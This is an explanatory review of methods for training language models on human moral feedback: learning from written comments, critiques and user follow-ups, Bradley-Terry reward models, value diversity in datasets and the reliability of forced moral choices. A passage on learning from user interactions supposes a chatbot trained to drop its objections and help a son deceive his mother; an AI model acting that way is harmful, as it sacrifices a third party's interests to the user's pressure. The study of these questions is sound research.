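The first factor on the right is how often the original model would write the response, and the second is how likely the response is to draw the comment. Suppose the original model writes Response A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, and the chance of drawing the comment "honest about her rights and kind to him" is 1% for A, 10% for B and 60% for C. The products are 0.005, 0.04 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 5%, 38% and 57%. Response C has gone from the least likely to the most likely, although nobody gave it a score.

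This works without the missing formula because the developer only needs examples of comments people wrote, not the probability of every comment they might have written. The feedback-conditional policy can also learn from bad responses and mixed verdicts, because a comment such as "too preachy" describes the kind of response that prompts it.

After this stage, Luo and colleagues had the model write new responses intended to earn favourable comments. A critic commented on these responses, and the model trained on the comments. If a response meant to earn praise drew criticism instead, the model learned to associate it with criticism.

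They tested the method on mathematics and general reasoning with a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the comments. The main competing method was GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 27.0% before training, 38.4% with GRPO and 38.7% with the new method. On three general-reasoning tests, the new method reached 47.8% and the best competing method 47.5%. The two approaches did about equally well, given how small these differences are. Without the second stage, the comments raised the mathematics average only to 28.8%.

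Another check confirmed that the model had learned what the comments meant. On one mathematics test, it got 68.5% of the problems right when the comment in front of the prompt was wholly favourable and 17.1% when it was wholly unfavourable. The style of the comments had a fairly small effect. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano imitate both professional reviewers and ordinary users, and accuracy was 2.5 points lower after training on the casual comments.

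The procedure still used some numbers. The researchers selected training problems for which the model had produced both right and wrong answers, and they used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to pick out the favourable comments. They also found that comments about length made training unstable. They attribute this to a cycle in which short answers were praised for being concise and the model then wrote even shorter ones. Praise for not preaching in one answer might likewise teach the model a general tendency, until the chatbot stopped raising moral objections at all.

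The method doesn't need to average the views of reviewers who disagree, an advantage for moral feedback that the mathematics tests couldn't show. One reviewer could ask for a response that respects the mother's right to know, another could ask for one that respects the family's custom of sparing her the news, and the same model might be able to produce both. But someone then has to choose which comment to put in front of the prompt, and on moral questions that choice decides much of what the feedback was supposed to decide.

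#### Learning from revisions and predicting the critic

Chatbots often improve an answer after criticism, but users want the first answer to be good. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning on whole exchanges, including the criticism, improved the revised answers but did little for the first ones. They developed two methods to carry the improvement over to first answers.

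In self-distillation, the model answers a prompt, receives a critique and writes a revision. Training then makes the revision more likely as a response to the original prompt, with no critique in view. The strength of the change depends on a weight:

weight = reward of the revision − average reward of the first answers

If four first answers to a puzzle earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.25. Each revision's weight is its score minus that average, so a correct revision gets 0.75 and becomes more likely, while a wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. Comparing the revisions with each other instead would fail when the critiques work best. If all four revisions are correct, none is better than average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

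In feedback modelling, the model learns to predict the critique word by word from the prompt and the answer, alongside the usual reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues argue that this helps most when the model nearly always fails, because a long run of zero rewards contains hardly any information, while each critique identifies a particular mistake. A model trained this way can also criticise its own drafts later, although in their tests the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

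The learner was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. All results below are for first answers without any critique.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, rewards only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 mathematics problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
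| LitBench stories, 1 to 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench tasks, 1 to 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on the puzzles and modest on mathematics. On WritingBench, feedback modelling barely beat GRPO over whole exchanges, which scored 6.29. To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced them with a sentence that stated only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse, which supports the idea that the critiques provide useful information beyond whether the answer is correct.

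The writing tests come closest to moral feedback, because there is no correct story. But in self-distillation, the critique only helps the model find a better answer, and the reward still determines whether training reinforces that answer. A program can compute the reward for a puzzle, and a language model judged the stories. For the son's request, the developer would need to score how morally good the revised reply is, and the comment was supposed to make such a score unnecessary. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines comments and rewards in the same way for product recommendations. A simulated shopper's comments prompt a second suggestion, and numerical rewards then grade both suggestions.

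### Comments from real users

The critics in these experiments were language models, which write a relevant critique whenever asked, but real users often give no feedback. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat, and it marked 26.5% of all user messages, or about 36% of those that follow an answer, as renewed attempts with feedback. Peng and colleagues found explicit feedback in only about 18% of follow-ups from the same collection. Jin and colleagues also counted users who merely refined or clarified their request, which probably explains much of the gap. The amount of feedback a developer has therefore depends partly on what the interpreter counts as feedback.

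To train on these messages, Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer in line with the user's next message, then treated the rewrite as preferred to the original. This turns the comment into a pairwise comparison that no user made. They discarded rewrites that an existing reward model scored below the original, partly to avoid following harmful requests, so the reward model's scores took precedence over the users' feedback. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they also replaced them with answers from a Llama model, so the users' comments were about different answers from the ones being rewritten.

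The models trained this way did better than the alternatives in tests of personalisation and instruction-following. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the comments in that experiment came from simulated users and only pointed out where a solution went wrong.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a rewrite nor a rating. They run the model on the same answer twice, once with the user's next message in view and once without, and compare the probability of each word:

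signal for a word = log P(word | conversation, next message) − log P(word | conversation)

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence about water being wet, and complains that he had asked for "YES or NO only". With the complaint in its context, the model assigns a lower probability to the superfluous words. If a word's probability drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the signal is about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the user's next message is on another subject, the probabilities with and without it hardly differ, and the model learns almost nothing. This solves much of the problem with silence, since an unrelated message counts as neither approval nor criticism.

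They trained on 14,000 real conversations from a part of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its creative writing score rose from 13.7 to 16.2. With 14,000 conversations picked at random, the gains were smaller and the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. These improvements are modest, but the training used remarks that people made for their own purposes and needed no annotators or separate reward model.

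Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the reward of the user in the conversation. Suppose the son answers Response B with "Stop lecturing me and write the note". Given that message, the model may assign a lower probability to the words of its refusal, and training would then move it towards Response A without considering the mother's interests. The researchers warn that their method can't tell benign signals from adversarial ones, and suggest that developers might add principles to the text the model receives with the user's message. Those principles could protect the mother, but they would come from whoever wrote them, not from the feedback.

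None of these experiments was designed to train a model on people's moral comments, and none checked whether a trained model had learned somebody's moral view. The real comments came from people judging summaries or trying to get a task done. The complaints about refusals in WildChat are probably the nearest thing to moral feedback in the data, and Peng and colleagues' interpreter overrode hundreds of them. Developers can now train on comments in several ways, so the 2024 verdict no longer holds in general, but it remains untested for moral comments. A direct test would have people comment on a set of moral cases, train one model on the comments and another on the same people's choices, and see which better predicts their judgements of new cases.

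### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Comments could also do badly in such a test, because people may not know why they judge as they do. In *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), Haidt, Björklund and Murphy describe interviews about harmless acts that most people find repellent. In the best-known story, a brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many participants called this wrong and gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed this out, they often kept their verdict but admitted they couldn't explain it. Haidt later argued that moral judgements mostly come from quick intuitions, and that people usually construct the reasons afterwards.

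On that view, the reviewer may have written "she has a right to know" as a respectable justification for a feeling he already had. A model trained on that sentence would then learn a principle he doesn't follow.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman challenged this interpretation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many participants didn't believe the siblings' act would do no harm. Someone who expects the siblings to suffer later has a reason for calling the act wrong, even if the interviewer doesn't allow that reason. Once the researchers took such doubts into account, few participants still seemed to be without reasons. For a developer, this suggests that a puzzling comment may be a sensible response to a slightly different case. For example, the reviewer may assume that the mother is bound to find out, even if the prompt states that she won't.

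In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements, then used a trick with the paper form to reverse the meaning of two of them. When the participants went back over their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. A comment can evidently be fluent and sincere and still fail to report what led to the judgement. But the experiment is a poor argument for replacing comments with ratings, because it casts just as much doubt on ratings. A participant who accepts a reversed rating may not have held the original view very firmly.

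Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), favour asking people to judge particular cases rather than explain their judgements. Machine learning can then look for the pattern in those judgements, even if nobody can put it into words. This is sensible if people judge cases more reliably than they explain them. The drawback is that a preference for Response C over Response A is compatible with several different values.

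A developer who has both kinds of feedback can check one against the other. If the reviewer really cares about the mother's right to know, he should object just as much to a gently worded lie, and relent if she had asked her family never to tell her. If his judgements of those cases agree with his comment, the developer has some reason to train on the comment. If they don't, the comment may be an afterthought, or the reviewer may have meant something narrower than he wrote. A follow-up question could help the developer find out which.

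## What does a choice between two responses teach a model?

Checking a comment against a person's choices helps only if those choices reveal something about the person's values. The way the Bradley-Terry formula turns choices into scores explains why developers rely on pairs of responses and what information they leave out.

### From choices to scores

Suppose 100 reviewers compare two of the responses to the daughter who wants to hide her father's cancer. Seventy choose Response C, which asks what he would want to know, and thirty choose Response A, which supplies the cover story.

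The formula gives each response a positive strength, s, and assumes that its chance of being the one chosen equals its share of the combined strength:

P(C over A) = s_C / (s_C + s_A)

Strengths of 7 and 3 fit the 70% here, and so do 70 and 30, because only the ratio matters. A neural network can output negative numbers, so the developer treats its output, r, as the logarithm of the strength. The strength is then e^r, which is always positive. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_C) gives the usual form:

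P(C over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_C − r_A))

The developer works backwards from choices to scores. The odds of choosing C are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the formula sets these odds equal to e^(r_C − r_A). The score difference is therefore ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The choices determine only this difference, so C could score 0.85 and A 0, or C 10.85 and A 10.

Because every response to a prompt has a score on the same scale, the formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. In an earlier example, 63 of 100 reviewers preferred Response B, the refusal, to A, so B scores 0.53 above A. C scores about 0.85 above A, which puts it about 0.32 above B. The formula predicts that about 58% of reviewers would choose C over B.

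A reward model learns these differences by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the recorded choices. The loss for one choice is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave the response the reviewer picked. If the model predicts 70% for C, a reviewer who picks C adds 0.36 to the loss and one who picks A adds 1.20. Each choice pushes the difference towards the chosen response by the probability the model gave the other one. When the difference is 0.85, the seventy reviewers who pick C each push it up by 0.3, and the thirty who pick A each push it down by 0.7. The fitting stops there because both sides total 21 and cancel out.

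A reviewer comparing two responses clicks once and doesn't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means, and the developer can use the click without interpreting it. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, people find such interactive feedback much easier to give than demonstrations, and they don't need to be able to do the task well themselves. They add that fitting a separate reward model lets the developer use ordinary supervised learning and test the reward model before using it to train anything else.

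However, the score difference measures how predictable a choice is, not how much anyone cares about it. If all 100 reviewers preferred a version of Response C without a typing error, the best-fitting difference between the two versions would be infinite, even if none of them cared much about the error. The difference between C and A would be only 0.85 even if the 70 reviewers who chose C thought that deceiving the father was a serious wrong. One hesitant reviewer who picked C seven times out of ten would also produce 0.85, so the number alone doesn't distinguish disagreement among reviewers from one reviewer's uncertainty.

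### The reason for the choice

Suppose a reward model scores a response on only two features, whether it respects the father's right to decide what he learns and whether it avoids deceit. Response C has both and Response A has neither. The difference of 0.85 is then the sum of the two weights, and the choices don't determine how much of it belongs to each. The split matters in the revised case, where the father once asked never to hear such news. Response A then has only the first feature and Response C only the second, so the difference becomes the weight on avoiding deceit minus the weight on his right to decide.

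| Weight on his right to decide | Weight on avoiding deceit | Predicted to choose C, original case | Predicted to choose C if he asked not to be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.425 | 0.425 | 70% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |

All three reward models fit the original choices equally well. Having another 10,000 reviewers compare C with A would make the 0.85 more precise, but it wouldn't show how to divide it between the two features. That requires asking reviewers a different question. A real reward model can use far more than two features, including a response's length and tone, so it has many more ways to fit the same choices by rewarding the wrong features.

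An accurate record of one person's decisions can mislead in the same way. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical digital assistant that answers a teacher's email. A student asks for more time on a thesis after a family emergency. The teacher values consistency and has declined such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal. But the teacher would have granted this one, because care for the student outweighs the rule in a case this serious. Researchers often overlook the difference between a record of choices and the values behind it. The paper cites Smart and colleagues' review of 94 papers on value alignment, which found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% neither defined nor described values.

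Some evidence about how often people choose a response because of its values comes from PRISM, a collection of human feedback that concentrates on subjects where people disagree. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes feedback from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples representative of the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants first filled in a survey about their background and how they wanted language models to behave. They then talked to several models on topics they chose, scored the responses and gave more detailed feedback. The researchers asked for some conversations about values and some about controversial subjects, and collected others without guidance for comparison.

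In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of chosen and rejected responses from the conversations about values and controversies. A language model read what participants had written about their preferences and labeled it with whichever of seven reasons applied.

| Reason | Share of written feedback |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factuality | 29.5% |
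| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Value alignment | 11.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because people often gave several reasons. The other two categories were safety and creativity. Even in conversations selected for their moral or political content, people cited values as a reason for their preference in only about one comment in nine. The share is probably smaller in ordinary chatbot feedback.

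The figure covers only stated reasons, and an unstated value may still have influenced the choice. A reviewer could call Response C "more helpful" because she thinks the daughter needs help to be honest with her father, and a classifier would reasonably classify her reason as helpfulness. People may also not mention their values when they comment on a chatbot's answer because they take them for granted. Conversely, a reviewer may give a moral reason that she thought of only after choosing.

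Yao and colleagues partly checked this. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of basic human values to estimate which values each response expressed, then divided the pairs into four equal groups by how far apart the two responses were. If values often decided the choice, people should mention them more as the responses diverge. The share mentioning values rose from 5.7% in the most similar group to 15.5% in the next, but then fell to 13.9% and to 10.4% in the most different group. This is evidence against treating every choice between morally different responses as a moral choice. It doesn't settle how often values matter, because two responses can be far apart in Schwartz's scheme without differing on anything the participant cares about.

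A reward model trained on such choices may therefore learn mostly about helpfulness and accuracy, even if the developer collected the choices as moral feedback. It may also learn the wrong moral lesson, because when someone rejects Response B for its clumsy writing, that choice also counts against its moral position.

A full answer in a person's own words can also leave their reasons unclear. Yao and colleagues also built a dataset, Re³Culture, from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Two participants agreed that media companies should be responsible for spreading misinformation, but the participant from Singapore stressed that information should be accurate and verifiable, and the participant from China stressed social harm and public order. They would presumably disagree about a true report that caused a panic. Yao and colleagues conclude that people should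 name and rank their values. Several projects now collect written reasons alongside choices.

### Values on which the responses do not differ

Even a developer who knew why people chose would learn nothing about a value that both responses express equally. If Responses B and C both avoid deceit, the weight on avoiding deceit adds the same amount to each score, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding deceit has no basis for choosing between B and C, and her choices won't reveal what she cares about, however many times she compares them.

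This would be a minor problem if developers showed people a wide range of responses. But the responses usually come from language models, which tend to express similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model nearly always writes secular replies, reviewers will usually be choosing between two secular replies, and the developer won't learn who wanted a religious one.

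To measure the gap, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose among four responses to each. One response was a language model's default answer. The researchers had curated the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

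Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found to be the main differences in values in a worldwide survey. One is secular and rational values versus traditional and religious ones. The other is self-expression and individual autonomy versus "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. On the first contrast, participants scored 1 for always choosing the secular response, 0 for always choosing the traditional one, and 0.5 for a balanced choice.

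People's scores clustered around the middle, but in every country a substantial number leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations of values. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced response. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time on responses they had written themselves. When the models answered in English, almost all of them leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range that the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models answering in Hindi moved towards traditional and survival values.

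Sampling more answers from the same model did little to help. Developers normally sample each response separately, using a setting called temperature to control how randomly the model picks its words. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four responses included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer, even at a high temperature. Raising the temperature didn't reliably increase the variety of values, so the grieving user could still get four secular replies in different words.

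Zhang and colleagues got more variety by asking one model for all four responses at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The prompt doesn't name any values, but it raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. So the models could write such answers but usually didn't by default.

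The researchers also tested whether the narrow range affects training by using four methods, including direct preference optimisation and GRPO, to try to move models towards each end of the two contrasts. All four methods worked poorly with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, and substantially better with responses that a single model had written under the new instruction. PRISM's participants came from many backgrounds, and its conversations often concerned values, so even a diverse group of reviewers can't make up for responses that are too much alike.

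Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a published dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so a developer can see disagreements over the same question.

The survey tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the figure of 41% may be out of date. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two contrasts are also very broad, and treat them as a minimum, because a dataset that can't reveal whether someone is religious or secular in outlook is unlikely to reveal subtler differences. Their remedy, though, depends on how the model varies its responses. A model asked for four responses to the daughter might vary only how firmly it refuses, without ever asking what her father would want. A value that the model leaves out would then still be missing from the comparisons. A developer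 can ask people outside the project to write some of the responses, but this costs much more than sampling them from a model.

Variety can also make the reason for a choice harder to identify. Two responses that differ in their values may also differ in length, accuracy and warmth, and a reviewer may choose between them for any of these reasons. A comparison reveals most about a value when the responses differ on that value and otherwise match closely. Zhang and colleagues' instruction requires the responses to differ in their values, but it doesn't require them to match in other ways.

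### Values about the whole pattern of decisions

People can't express some moral views by choosing between two responses to one request, however well the developer writes the responses. Suppose a program makes ten decisions, each of which delays treatment for a member of group G or group H. A woman wants the groups to share this harm equally, with five delays each. If the developer shows her one of the ten decisions and asks who should wait, neither answer can express that view.

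Her answer depends on the other nine decisions. If five or more of them delay a member of G, she wants someone from H to wait this time. Otherwise, she wants someone from G to wait. The nine decisions can turn out in 512 ways, and half of these favour each answer. She therefore has no reason to pick either, and if the developer insists on an answer, her choices will look random.

The formula turns an even split into a score difference of ln(0.5/0.5), which is 0. The developer would conclude that she doesn't care who waits. A program that delayed G all ten times would then score as well as one that delayed each group five times, although she would find the first outrageous.

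A slight additional preference makes this worse. Perhaps she knows some people in H, so she chooses to delay G 55% of the time. The difference in scores is now 0.20, and a program that picks the higher-scoring option in each case will delay G all ten times. Every decision then follows her weakest view, and the scores don't reflect her strongest view at all.

Flanigan and Si prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) that this can happen. They assume that a person judges a decision rule by several priorities, each with its own weight. A priority is inseparable if judging one case by it can require knowing what the rule does in others. One of their proofs uses an even smaller example, in which two goods are handed out one at a time, each to either of two people. The person whose views the developer wants to learn is related to one of the two, and puts 90% of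 the weight on equal shares and 10% on favouring family.

| Rule | Equality (weight 0.9) | Family (weight 0.1) | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to the relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both goods to the other person | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In either decision, equality is a reason to give the good to the relative if the other good goes to the stranger, and to the stranger if the other goes to the relative. These reasons cancel out, so only the family priority affects the choice. A learner that assumes it can judge each case separately will give both goods to the relative. This person values that rule at 0.10 and sharing at 0.95.

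More data wouldn't correct the mistake. Flanigan and Si show that someone who cares mostly about equality can make exactly the same choices as someone who cares only about family but answers less consistently. Since the formula allows for inconsistent answers, no method can tell these two people apart using such comparisons alone. This holds even if the developer knows that some people care about equality and asks every possible question an unlimited number of times.

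A priority that doesn't cancel out completely can still lead to the wrong rule. In another of their examples, a person wants one recipient to get slightly more than half of the goods. The person slightly favours that recipient in each comparison, and a learner that treats each case separately gives that recipient everything. The learned rule fits the choices perfectly, so the developer would see no sign of a problem.

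#### What the proof assumes

The proof concerns a mathematical model of a person, and its assumptions may not fit everyone. The most important assumption is that the person considers every way the other decisions could turn out and gives no extra weight to the likely ones. Real people may have particular outcomes in mind. If the woman believes that hospitals already make members of G wait longer, she will usually choose to delay members of H, and her choices will then contain some information about equality. She might also remember her earlier answers and alternate between the groups, but a learner that ignored the order of her answers would still get an even split.

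For a priority to disappear completely, the backgrounds must also balance exactly. In Flanigan and Si's strict definition, half of the possible backgrounds favour each option, all by the same amount. The case of the ten delays doesn't quite meet this definition, because one more delay for G matters more when G already has eight than when it has five. But the amounts still cancel, because they come in equal and opposite pairs. Inseparability is much more common than this exact balance. Flanigan and Si prove that when each task gives a good to one of two people from a group of at least three, and every pairing can occur, concern for whoever is worst off is inseparable in every comparison.

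They also prove that the Bradley-Terry formula fits their model exactly only if every priority can be judged one case at a time and the person can always decide. The second condition is doubtful too, since people may feel torn or indifferent. But the ten delays cause trouble even for someone who never feels torn or indifferent about a whole rule.

#### From allocations to chatbots

Flanigan and Si use examples such as deciding who should receive a kidney, where the whole rule is easy to describe. They argue that the result also applies to language models, with prompts in place of cases and responses in place of decisions, because it concerns how much information comparisons contain.

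In the diagnosis case, a reviewer may have no firm view on whether a chatbot should help families keep such secrets, but feel strongly that it should treat the daughter hiding her father's illness and the son hiding his mother's in the same way. Flanigan and Si call this priority equal treatment and show that pairwise choices can fail to capture it too. If the developer shows this reviewer only the daughter's request, the right answer depends on what the chatbot tells the son, which the reviewer can't see. Similarly, one essay in favour of a policy isn't evidence of political bias if the chatbot writes equally good essays against it.

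Many moral judgements about a chatbot's response don't depend on its other responses. Someone who thinks it wrong to deceive the father will think so whatever the chatbot tells other families, and a comparison can record that view. The result therefore matters most for fairness, balance and consistency, which are properties of many responses together.

Training a language model also differs from choosing a rule from scratch, because the model already has habits. If two responses get the same score, reinforcement learning doesn't favour either, and the model will tend to keep its existing habit. A model that already treated sons and daughters differently would probably continue to do so, since the reviewers' choices would not discourage it.

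The woman could easily say whether she prefers five delays for each group or ten for G. That is also a choice between two options, so the difficulty comes from asking about one decision at a time. But a standard reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't represent a preference about a set of ten. A developer would have to score whole sets of responses, or test the finished model with matched prompts such as the son's and the daughter's. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words first, then interpreting their choices in light of those priorities. They leave open how to translate the words into mathematics.

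## How reliably do people answer forced moral choices?

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for people contradicting themselves, but it treats each contradiction as random noise around a settled preference. This works if people usually prefer one of the two options and would choose it again next week. Several experiments have tested this assumption, mostly by asking whom a machine or a hospital should save. The questions were usually forced choices, meaning people could not call a tie or decline to answer.

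### Surveys with no option for equal treatment

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. For each question, visitors had to choose between two outcomes, such as the death of an elderly pedestrian or a young one. The questions varied nine attributes, including the number of people at risk and their age, sex and social status, and the study estimated how much each attribute affected the choices. Visitors most strongly favoured sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women over men and people of higher status over those of lower status, though less strongly.

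Bigman and Gray objected in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that visitors to the Moral Machine website could not ask for equal treatment. Someone who thinks a car should ignore sex still has to save either the man or the woman, and the analysis counts that choice as evidence of how much weight the car should give to sex. When Bigman and Gray ran surveys with an added option to treat the two people equally, most participants chose it when the people differed in sex, age or status.

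The two results are compatible. The Moral Machine measured which victims people prefer to spare if the car has to distinguish between them, while Bigman and Gray asked whether it should distinguish at all. A car maker needs to know whether people want the car to distinguish before it can use their preferences about whom to spare. If it has only the forced choices, it may turn a slight preference among people who would rather have equal treatment into a rule for deciding who dies. However, some people may choose equal treatment because it is a respectable answer.

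### Who should get the kidney?

Much of the later evidence comes from an overlapping group of researchers, including Conitzer, who study how people would allocate donated kidneys. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used people's choices between hypothetical patients to estimate how much priority each kind of patient should have. A kidney exchange, which matches patients with other patients' willing donors, could then use these estimates to break ties between equally good sets of matches. The method depends on people having a preference between the patients they see.

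In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while the other, of 62, could also answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". The second group chose the coin flip in about 30% of its answers.

| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Less popular patient's share |
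|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | 16.6% |
| Coin allowed, 275 coin flips left out | 581 | 74 | 11.3% |
| Coin allowed, each flip split between the patients | 718.5 | 211.5 | 22.7% |

The share in the first row should be close to 22.7% if undecided people picked at random when forced, and close to 11.3% if they split the same way as everyone else. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both explanations statistically. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin split about 71 to 29 in favour of the more popular patient when they had to choose. A forced answer from an undecided person therefore contains some information, but the record doesn't show that the person was only leaning towards that answer.

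Forcing a choice can make a trivial difference look important. McElfresh and colleagues describe two kidney patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who were forced to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less. When they could flip a coin instead, most preferred to do that. A model trained only on the forced answers would learn that one extra drink a week should usually decide who gets the kidney.

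People are undecided for different reasons. In a second experiment, 132 people each answered 40 questions with the option of flipping a coin, and 26 never used it. For the other 106, the researchers compared several formulas for predicting each person's answers. A rule that people flip the coin when the patients seem about equally deserving fitted best for 29 people, and a rule that they flip it when both patients seem highly deserving fitted best for 22. A standard choice formula fitted best for only five. A small neural network fitted best for 30, but it doesn't explain why they were undecided. The researchers fitted each formula to only 20 answers per person, so they may have misclassified many people. Still, the variety is a reason not to treat every undecided answer as a tie.

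### Do people give the same answer twice?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated every time, with the patients and their features in a different order. They analysed the answers of 52 people in the main study and 19 in an earlier, simpler one.

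Nearly everyone agreed on three of the six repeated questions, and in the main study people gave their own usual answer to these more than 99% of the time. On the three controversial questions, they gave their usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these, people chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and supports an elderly relative, and one who would gain 20 years and supports nobody. The patients also differed in weight, time on the waiting list and how much they could work afterwards. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

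People are less consistent than these percentages suggest. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time and each answer is independent, any two of her answers will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A developer who asks her only once can't tell whether she gave her usual answer.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers. In the main study, participants saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also spent longer on answers that differed from their usual one. For the question about the elderly relative, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answers. People were least consistent when a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their choices gave the two patients similar scores.

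Boerstler and colleagues point out that this is a problem for anyone trying to learn a person's values, because people answer close questions least reliably, and those questions are the most informative about how a person trades one consideration against another.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with eight features per patient and far more people, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Of 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. People who come back for three sessions are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so the rates could be higher among the general public.

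The evidence on repetition is limited because the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently. The questions also covered only one subject, although Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar range for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer.

### Noise or a change of mind?

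A consistency score doesn't show why someone's answers changed. A woman who chooses Patient A in six sessions and Patient B in the next four may have changed her mind, while a man whose six As and four Bs come in no particular order may never have decided. Both get the same score, because each gives their more common answer 60% of the time.

To look for real changes, both research teams fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions. In Boerstler and colleagues' main study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible comparisons, and two models of different people agreed on 73.4%, so people were only slightly more similar to their earlier selves than to each other. Some disagreement is inevitable because each model was fitted to only 60 answers. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed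 rule. Two models of the same simulated participant agreed 88.6% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues treat the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide, but part of the gap may be noise. The artificial participants never made mistakes, while a real person who kept the same rule and sometimes misapplied it would also produce models that disagreed.

The time between sessions provides a better test of real drift, because random mistakes shouldn't become more common as sessions get further apart. In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). That suggests some real drift over about two weeks, but not much for most people.

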